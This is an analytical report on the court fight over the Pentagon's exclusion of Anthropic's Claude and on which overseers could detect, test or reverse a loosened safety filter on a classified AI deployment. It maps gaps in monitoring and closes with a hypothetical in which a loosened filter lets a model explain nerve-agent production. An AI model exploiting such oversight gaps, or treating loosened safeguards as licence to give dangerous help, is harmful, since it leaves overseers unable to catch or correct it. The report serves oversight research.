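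On 8 April, the Washington judges had refused Anthropic's first request, which was to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

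The refusal allowed the Department to keep removing Claude all summer. Lin's injunction blocked the designation under section 3252, but the exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force.

At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked about the unpredictability of AI. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone could not justify singling out Anthropic, since the Department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. In his opinion for himself and Rao, Katsas gave a reason more specific to the company.

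He started from the statute's reference to "any person", which doesn't require the supplier to be an enemy. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The courts therefore don't contradict each other on the meaning of the two definitions.

#### Training as manipulation

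Anthropic says it trains restrictions into Claude that keep the model from doing certain tasks. The majority ruled that this amounts to manipulating Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of "manipulate".

If Claude refused to answer the analyst's question about the captured notebook, no one at Anthropic would have intended to obstruct the analyst. On the majority's reading, the training that caused the refusal could still count as manipulation, because it changes what the product will do.

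Anthropic argued that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to acts done with bad motives. The majority replied that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The wording gives this some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" only to the introduction of unwanted functions.

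The approach also makes sense from the customer's side, because a refusal that causes a missile defence system to fail is dangerous even if the vendor meant well.

The majority then asked whether the Department had enough evidence, and found "ample support". Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work that the Department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. This fear still applies even though Michael's claim about remote access failed, because a vendor trains a model before delivering it.

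Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests, but Lin found that the two limits in dispute were purely contractual. The majority's evidence therefore does not fully support its fear, which also depends on assuming that Anthropic would turn its contractual limits into trained refusals in a later model, or go beyond them, and that the Department's tests would miss the change. This is possible, but Anthropic's help in fixing the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is evidence against it.

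The breadth of the definition is also a problem. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them manipulate their products by this definition. If OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the Department's classified service, as it says, it has more power to block a lawful request than Anthropic ever had. A vendor's remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but this protects little if judges defer to the secretary on both points.

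#### Procedure and constitutional claims

Anthropic also complained that the Department had skipped the procedure in section 4713. The statute normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but the head of an agency can postpone the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth declared such an interest on 3 March. Anthropic pointed out that the Department still wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. The Department could fairly answer that removing a model from military systems immediately might be more dangerous than replacing it gradually, though this explains the continued use better than the lack of notice.

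The majority rejected all of Anthropic's challenges, including those based on procedure, due process and free speech. To uphold the exclusion, it had to conclude either that the Department followed the rules or that any breach was harmless. The argument that a breach was harmless was stronger in Washington than in California, because by September the Department had heard Anthropic's objections and apparently kept to its position. Anthropic had asked the Department to reconsider and told the court on 4 June that it had received a decision. A second petition followed, which the judges joined to the first.

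A hearing after a decision is still a weaker protection than one before it, because officials who have publicly called a company a threat have a reason not to admit a mistake. Five weeks before its ruling on Anthropic, the same appeals court ruled on Hesai, which the Department had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court refused to presume that a chance to respond before the decision became final would have made no difference. Lin quoted that passage when she rejected the claim of harmless error.

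The two courts' rulings are hardest to reconcile on free speech. Some of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin also reviewed the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic, which were harder to defend as precautions and came in openly hostile posts. The Washington judges reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Department's own supply chain. But Hegseth made both that exclusion and the designation Lin considered retaliatory on the same day, after the same dispute. A judge who believed that he mainly wanted to make an example of Anthropic would have had trouble believing that he used one statute to punish the company and the other only to protect the military.

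### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, thought the majority had misread section 4713. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Two imaginary vendors illustrate her distinction between open and hidden restrictions. The first states in its contract with the Department that its model may not choose targets without a human. The second promises a model for every lawful use but secretly trains it to fail when asked to choose targets. Neither model will choose targets on its own, but the Department can plan around the first vendor's restriction by negotiating or buying another model. It may discover the second vendor's restriction only when an operation goes wrong.

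An emergency power to exclude suppliers without advance notice suits the second vendor well. It seems unnecessary against the first, because the government can solve the problem by simply not buying from it. Lin drew a similar distinction about the older statute when she contrasted covert acts with public positions on contract terms.

The list of verbs in section 4713 also gives Henderson's reading some support. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it. Sabotaging a system or adding malicious functions is something a supplier does to its customer, usually in secret, and extracting data from a government system sounds like theft. By that approach, "otherwise manipulate" would mean some other kind of tampering, and it would be odd to say a vendor tampered with its own model by training it in the way it had announced.

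The majority can reply that an announced restriction is only part of the danger. Katsas was concerned about a vendor that blocks work the Department believes the contract allows. If the two sides disagree about what counts as surveillance, for instance, the vendor might in good faith train the model to follow its own interpretation, and the Department might learn of the difference too late.

This is a good reason to test each version and define the terms carefully, but the Department needed some evidence that Anthropic would go beyond its stated limits. Henderson saw no evidence of malice. Bloomberg Government reported that at the argument in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The majority thought malice irrelevant, so her point about the evidence matters only if she read the statute correctly. If she did, the record strongly supports her, because the government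 had abandoned its most serious accusation.

Henderson was on the panel that refused in April to suspend the exclusion. Her final vote is consistent with that refusal, because a ruling on emergency relief settles only what happens while the case continues, and the judges also agreed to hear the case quickly. The final vote did not follow party lines exactly. President Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson.

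### What the rulings settle about authority

Nobody in either case disputed that the Department may stop buying from a vendor whose limits it dislikes. The Washington ruling goes further, allowing the Department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. An aircraft maker might have to keep Claude out of a fighter contract, but it could still use the model to plan a factory for passenger jets. Huamani notes that the exclusion does not cover the rest of the federal government.

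The rulings did not give the Department the power to change Claude. Neither court ordered Anthropic to delete a contract term, retrain its model, switch off a classifier or deliver a version with fewer refusals, and the government had not asked for such an order. It had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel these changes but chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so the courts did not decide whether it could have forced a vendor to supply a model without limits.

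Neither court released the Department from its existing usage terms, so Anthropic's two limits presumably still applied while the Department continued to use Claude.

The Washington ruling matters more for a vendor whose refusals the military objects to. The D.C. Circuit hears all challenges to exclusions under section 4713, and its later panels have to follow its earlier decisions. A secretary who wants to exclude another American vendor can use that statute instead of section 3252. Lin's ruling still helps a vendor that faces a ban on all its business with contractors, or open retaliation by civilian agencies, but other district judges don't have to follow it.

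The Department has therefore gained bargaining power over safeguards but not control of them. A vendor can keep its model's trained refusals, but it may then lose its military customers, including the contractors that build the model into their own products. A company with little defence business might accept that loss, but one that has just spent a year obtaining clearances and fitting its model into classified systems may decide, without a court order, to train a model that refuses less.

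### Appeals and the replacement of Claude

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Appeals courts grant few such requests, but Anthropic's has better prospects than most because the panel was divided, the case raises a new question about AI, and a related ruling found retaliation. If the full court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

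In California, the government appealed the temporary injunction on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington judges had ruled. Lin's August judgment was still in effect on the day of that ruling, according to ABC News. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, may reach its own view on retaliation. If it agreed with Lin, two appeals courts would have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same conduct, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

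The Department missed its own deadline for removing Anthropic's products, but by Michael's account it had moved most of its classified AI work to other vendors two weeks before the Washington ruling. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, the Department would not have to bring Claude back, and if it did, it would have to pay to move a second time.

Accounts differ on whether the government formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Department cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. In California, however, the government opposed an injunction partly on the ground that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The temporary injunction may explain some of the difference.

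Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offers its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

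## Who can check a change of safeguards on a classified network

The two courts ruled on whether the Department of Defense could exclude a vendor. Neither had to decide whether anyone had properly changed a safeguard on a model already in use. A judge is unlikely to see such a case until somebody outside the responsible office learns of the change. An overseer who learns of it still has to test how the system now behaves, then restore the old setting or persuade someone who can.

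### Rules for national security systems

Most federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It tells them to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't apply to national security systems, which include the military's classified networks.

National security systems had separate AI guidance from 2024, under the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) lists evaluation by an "independent reviewing authority" and channels for whistleblowers among the guidance's safeguards. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, adds that agencies had sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards.

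President Trump rescinded that guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date. The annex might require officials to record every changed safeguard, but the public would have no way of knowing.

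The public text mostly covers changes that vendors make. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The text does not require an agency to tell the vendor, Congress or anyone else when the agency itself loosens a safeguard. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping the use lawful.

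This policy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards on the Department's classified service. If OpenAI tightened a classifier on its own initiative, an official could call that a material modification. The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year. OpenAI could therefore risk losing the contract by changing its classifier, even if the contract gives it the right to do so.

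The advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism seems fair on surveillance, because the memorandum forbids only the "unauthorized or unlawful" kind and so does nothing about data that the government may lawfully buy.

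### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department's best-known internal check on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a further approval before the military uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can request a waiver if there is an urgent military need, and the deputy secretary of defense decides whether to grant it.

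Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person could assess an area, decide to send the weapon there and let it operate by itself.

The directive probably wouldn't apply to most changes to a language model. Toh points out that the strictest review covers only weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". If Google loosened a filter so Gemini would rank targets for an officer to approve, the officer's approval would probably keep the system outside that review.

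*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for a new definition under which software that selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants an update. If the Department adopted the broader definition, many more models would need approval. The directive's 2023 text calls for retesting the autonomous weapons it already covers after software changes, to check that safety features still work.

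President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. The armed services committees should know, because a 2023 law requires the Department to brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive.

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires the Department to notify congressional committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must explain why the Department granted the waiver, which weapon it covers and how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues note a gap, since the Department need not send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on lethal autonomous weapons.

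Section 1061 is probably the closest thing in American law to a duty to report a lifted safeguard. But it covers only the Department's own rule for weapons, so no one has to report it when an office loosens a vendor's filter on an analyst's chat tool.

The Department's lawyers review new weapons too, and Hegseth has been pressing them to work faster. In a 28 September memorandum on defences against drones, he said that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change creates new risk". An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.

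These rules apply only to counter-drone systems, and haste is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But they show how a changed filter could go unreviewed. An engineer who thinks of a filter as an ordinary setting wouldn't call adjusting it a material change, so the safety reviewers might never hear of it.

### The Department's testers, AI office and inspector general

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major military systems and reports on them to the secretary and Congress. In principle, this office could give a model the same permitted and forbidden requests before and after a change and compare the answers. In May 2025, however, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. It also concentrates on major programmes, so it might never notice a filter on a chat service.

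A Senate bill could move some testing closer to the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that section 917 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that in December the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee signalled doubts about such a command.

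The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the main responsibility for AI across the Department, including what the Department calls Responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). The Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that oversees them had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The council where officials from across the Department discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter saying how often it should meet.

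Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The office now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its limits. An employee who objected to a loosened filter would be objecting to an official who has spent a year arguing against vendors' restrictions, though Michael may well want careful testing, since he also has to answer for systems that fail.

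The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their system's requirements didn't align with the Department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the tenets encourage monitoring.

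Ten projects are too few to describe all 378, and some were at an early stage. The auditors were also studying how well the Department follows its own guidance, not safeguards that a vendor had loosened. Still, the answers about monitoring are worrying, because a changed filter is most likely to cause problems after deployment, when there might be no one monitoring it. The tenets can't compel anyone to do so either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the document containing them "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

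Congress ordered a more formal assessment in Section 1533 of the 2026 act, which creates a team, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Vendors will probably have replaced several generations of models by then.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year. This rule is easy to apply, but the number of users is a poor measure of danger. Some of the most sensitive models could fall below the threshold because few people have the clearance to use them. Basumallik and colleagues think the threshold may exclude some of the most powerful systems in highly consequential uses.

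The Department requires better records when teams use AI to help write software. Since 8 September 2026, those teams have had to record which models and versions they used, and approved services must let designated officials audit how those services are used (as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains). If a programmer uses a model to write part of a supply program, the Department should be able to find out which version it was. The instruction doesn't apply to an analyst who asks the same model about a captured notebook. Even in the programmer's case, someone might loosen a filter without changing the version number.

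The inspector general can open an inquiry with or without a complaint, and can obtain classified records. Such an inquiry is probably the best internal way to find out who approved a change and why. But the inspector general can only recommend that the Department restore a safeguard. The secretary may stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and the inspector general must then inform Congress.

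### Congress and its auditors

The armed services and intelligence committees can demand documents, question officials in closed hearings and change the law. But they depend on the Department to tell them what has happened. Senator Warren, for example, had to ask Hegseth for the text of the vendor agreements.

Congress has tried to solve this by requiring more reports. By 2020 it was asking the Department for about 1,400 a year, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Michael said he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. If the report concerned a model's safeguards, the committee might be relying on a description generated by that same model, though a careful official could correct the draft.

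Section 6602 of the 2026 act requires the intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its safety and lawfulness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for models that are also widely available to the public. An agency that repeated its tests after every change would notice if a loosened filter let through more harmful answers. Toh calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the 2024 guidance and doubts that general criteria like "safety" will achieve much unless agencies turn them into concrete specifications.

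Congress can have trouble finding out whether the bodies it orders have been set up. The 2026 act ordered the Department to set up a senior committee on advanced AI by 1 April. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it had done so, although the law didn't require an announcement.

The Government Accountability Office gave Congress the most detailed findings of 2026, but published them more than two years after a Senate committee requested the review in a report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. Its auditors also cannot enforce their recommendations. The Department agreed with those on staffing and the council's charter, but the auditors had to suggest that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

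A committee's strongest response to a changed filter would be to withhold money or write a requirement into law, either of which would take months. A chairman who telephoned the deputy secretary might get the filter restored the same afternoon, but the chairman would first have to know about the change.

### The surveillance court, the privacy board and federal testers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certain kinds of surveillance and reviews the rules for handling the information collected. If the government used a model to search that information, the court could ask how the model worked and restrict how officials used the data. But the court relies heavily on the government to describe the system and report mistakes. It ordinarily would not supervise phone-location records that an agency buys from a broker.

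The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified material when it reviews counterterrorism programmes. It could examine how an agency uses a model to find suspects, but it can only give advice. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs to begin new reviews.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests vendors' models under voluntary agreements. It could compare a government version with the commercial one if it received both. It can't order a vendor to hand over a model or order the military to stop using one.

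In a June memorandum, President Trump directed the secretary of defense, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to develop test methods for national security AI. They had until 3 October to submit methods that would, among other things, verify that high-security systems meet requirements and continue to meet them. Such a check could catch a changed filter if the requirements specified the filter's settings and somebody repeated the check after each change. The methods may remain classified.

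Other work on safeguards is also secret. Defense One reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Secrecy may be necessary if knowing the measures would help an attacker, but it means legislators outside the discussions cannot judge whether the measures work.

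### Vendors, whistleblowers and records requests

A vendor that runs its own service is in the best position to notice a change, since its own staff would usually make the change. They could test the result the same day and restore the old setting. OpenAI says it has this kind of access on the Department's classified service, but Anthropic had no such access to its copies of Claude.

A vendor that does learn of a change has a commercial reason not to complain publicly, since the customer has just excluded another supplier and could do the same to it. Much of what the vendor knows would also be classified.

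A cleared engineer could take a concern to an inspector general and, on intelligence matters, from there to the intelligence committees. Giving classified details to a reporter could lead to prosecution. The engineer would also have to recognise that something was wrong. An engineer who raises a threshold at an analyst's request may see only a routine fix, and the user who later misuses the system has no reason to report it. Alex Turner could criticise Google's agreement in public partly because he was writing about reported contract terms rather than what happened on the network.

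Freedom of information suits give the public documents it would not otherwise see, including the one in which the Department asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". But the documents in that case contain redactions, and there is a dispute over which version the parties signed. A requester can sometimes learn what an office asked for, but can't test the model or order anyone to change it back.

The table applies to a filter that someone loosens after the model is already in use.

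| Overseer | Would it learn of the change? | Could it test the result? | Could it reverse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department lawyers | If someone asks for advice | No; they assess legality | No, but they can advise against a use |
| Officials under Directive 3000.09 | If the change affects an autonomous weapon and someone reports it | They can require tests | They can withhold approval, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
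| Operational test office | If it already oversees the system | Yes, with access and enough staff | No; it reports to the secretary and Congress |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | If it runs the platform or someone tells it | Yes, with enough staff | On a platform it runs |
| Inspector general | Through a complaint or an inquiry | It can obtain records and expert help | No; it makes recommendations |
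| Armed services and intelligence committees | If the Department, an auditor or a whistleblower tells them | Only with outside technical help | Through laws, funding or political pressure |
| Government Accountability Office | During a review | To some extent, with the Department's cooperation | No; it makes recommendations |
| Surveillance court | If the change affects surveillance it supervises and the government reports it | No, but it can demand explanations | It can restrict the handling of data it supervises |
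| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | During a counterterrorism review, if it has a quorum | To some extent | No; it gives advice |
| Federal AI testing bodies | If someone gives them the changed system | Yes | No |
| Vendor's cleared staff | Usually, on a service the vendor runs | Yes, on that service | Yes, but a material change now needs government approval |
| Whistleblowers | If their work brings them into contact with it | Sometimes | No, but they can alert someone who may |
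| Freedom of information requesters | Perhaps, months or years later | No | No |

### Bills, the accord and embedded evaluators

Several proposals in Congress would give these overseers more information. The obvious bill to include them in is the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not finished when the fiscal year began in October. Banner and Backbone, a newsletter, reported that the House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July. An attempt to limit debate on taking up the Senate's version, S. 4784, failed by 50 to 46, and the bill had not reached a floor vote.

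Negotiators were still working on a combined bill late in the year, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. One analyst expected it to be delayed until early 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January, with Adam Smith and Jack Reed in line to lead the armed services committees. If the bill isn't law by then, it expires with the old Congress, and the new majority could write a different one.

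The House subcommittee text, released by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Department might therefore report more problems while having less time to find them before deployment.

Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft would require an updated policy on autonomous weapons within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The Senate committee's draft sets much more detailed rules for these weapons, but doesn't directly address the existing power to waive Directive 3000.09. Putting the directive into law would stop a secretary from rewriting it, although a broad power to waive the law could have much the same effect as rewriting it.

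Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the bill that comes closest to addressing safeguards. She introduced it on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would create a category of high-consequence AI that includes support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the Department's own systems, and certain analysis of people in the United States. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing before operational use. That official would first have to ensure that the Department had tested the application, reviewed its legality, and set up logs and continuous monitoring.

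The Department would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of these applications, and describe the key safeguards. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours after deployment. The committees could compare the system's later behaviour with the notice, but they couldn't learn from the notice alone that someone had loosened a filter six months after deployment.

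Gillibrand's definition of an incident includes "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts, safety filters or monitoring systems. It would cover a contractor secretly switching off a filter, though probably not an authorised official ordering the same change. The definition is useful against sabotage, but overseers who want to know what the Department has chosen to change would also need notice of authorised alterations.

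Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the government awards a contract, and wants a "five-second rule" that gives a person at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon fires. Five seconds is better than none, but it leaves very little time to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls on Congress to use the 2027 act.

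The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The bill would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Such a ban would protect people even if nobody learned that a model's filter had changed.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could examine how a company decides to train a government version that refuses less. The auditor would also need a clearance and the customer's permission to examine the copy on a classified network. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't oblige the Department to grant either.

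Earlier in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might be able to test a government version before delivery, which would be better than a vendor testing its own work. Once the model is on the Department's network, though, they would know no more than the vendor does. They could see more on a service that OpenAI runs, if the government cleared them.

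### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. If a vendor sells a model to the public and a separate version to an army, the Act covers the public model but not the army's version. Regulators could therefore know a great deal about the public model without knowing anything about how someone changed the army's version. Member states can still set rules for their own armed forces.

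Britain has no general AI statute for its military. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks in their part of the organisation, so an investigator would at least know whom to ask about a changed filter. But the ministry can rewrite its own directive, much as the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09.

British intelligence agencies face a stronger check on large collections of personal data. They generally need a warrant to keep and examine such data. A minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner approves it, although Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. An agency that wanted a model to summarise the movements of a city's residents would probably need a full warrant. The commissioner would learn about the data even if nobody mentioned the filter, and could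 refuse approval. These rules do not cover the armed forces in the same way.

### One filter, from request to review

Suppose the analyst with the captured notebook uses a Gemini model that the Department hosts in a military data centre, and a filter blocks the question about the nerve agent. The analyst asks the office that runs the platform to loosen the filter. None of the American rules described above requires the office to ask for a written reason, though a careful office would.

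The office turns to Google, whose agreement reportedly requires it to help adjust its filters. If Google's staff do the work, the company knows about the change and may keep a record of it. The publicly known terms don't require Google to keep a record or to notify anyone outside the Department. If the office can raise the threshold by itself, Google may never learn of the change.

Standard federal security controls require records of configuration changes, but the organisation that runs the system decides which kinds of change to record. If its security plan lists filter settings, there should be an entry showing when an engineer changed the threshold and who approved it. Otherwise, there may be no written record of the old threshold.

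The new setting applies to everyone on the platform unless the engineer restricts it to the analyst's team. Before releasing it, the office should try a set of forbidden requests to see how many the model now answers. No published rule clearly requires that test for a model that isn't part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, so the change doesn't need approval from the three senior officials or a waiver from the deputy secretary. Congress gets no notice under section 1061, and nobody has to notify the Department's own AI office.

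The analyst gets a useful answer. Four months later, a clerk on the same platform asks how to make the agent, and the model explains. The log may contain the whole exchange, but somebody has to read it. If a colleague notices and complains, the inspector general can investigate. But without the old setting or a test from before the change, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the old filter would have stopped the clerk.

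If nobody complains, the next scheduled check could be the assessment under section 1533, which the Department must finish by January 2028. It would cover this platform if at least 500 people used it in a year. The assessors would test the filter as they found it, and without a record, they might not know it had once been stricter.
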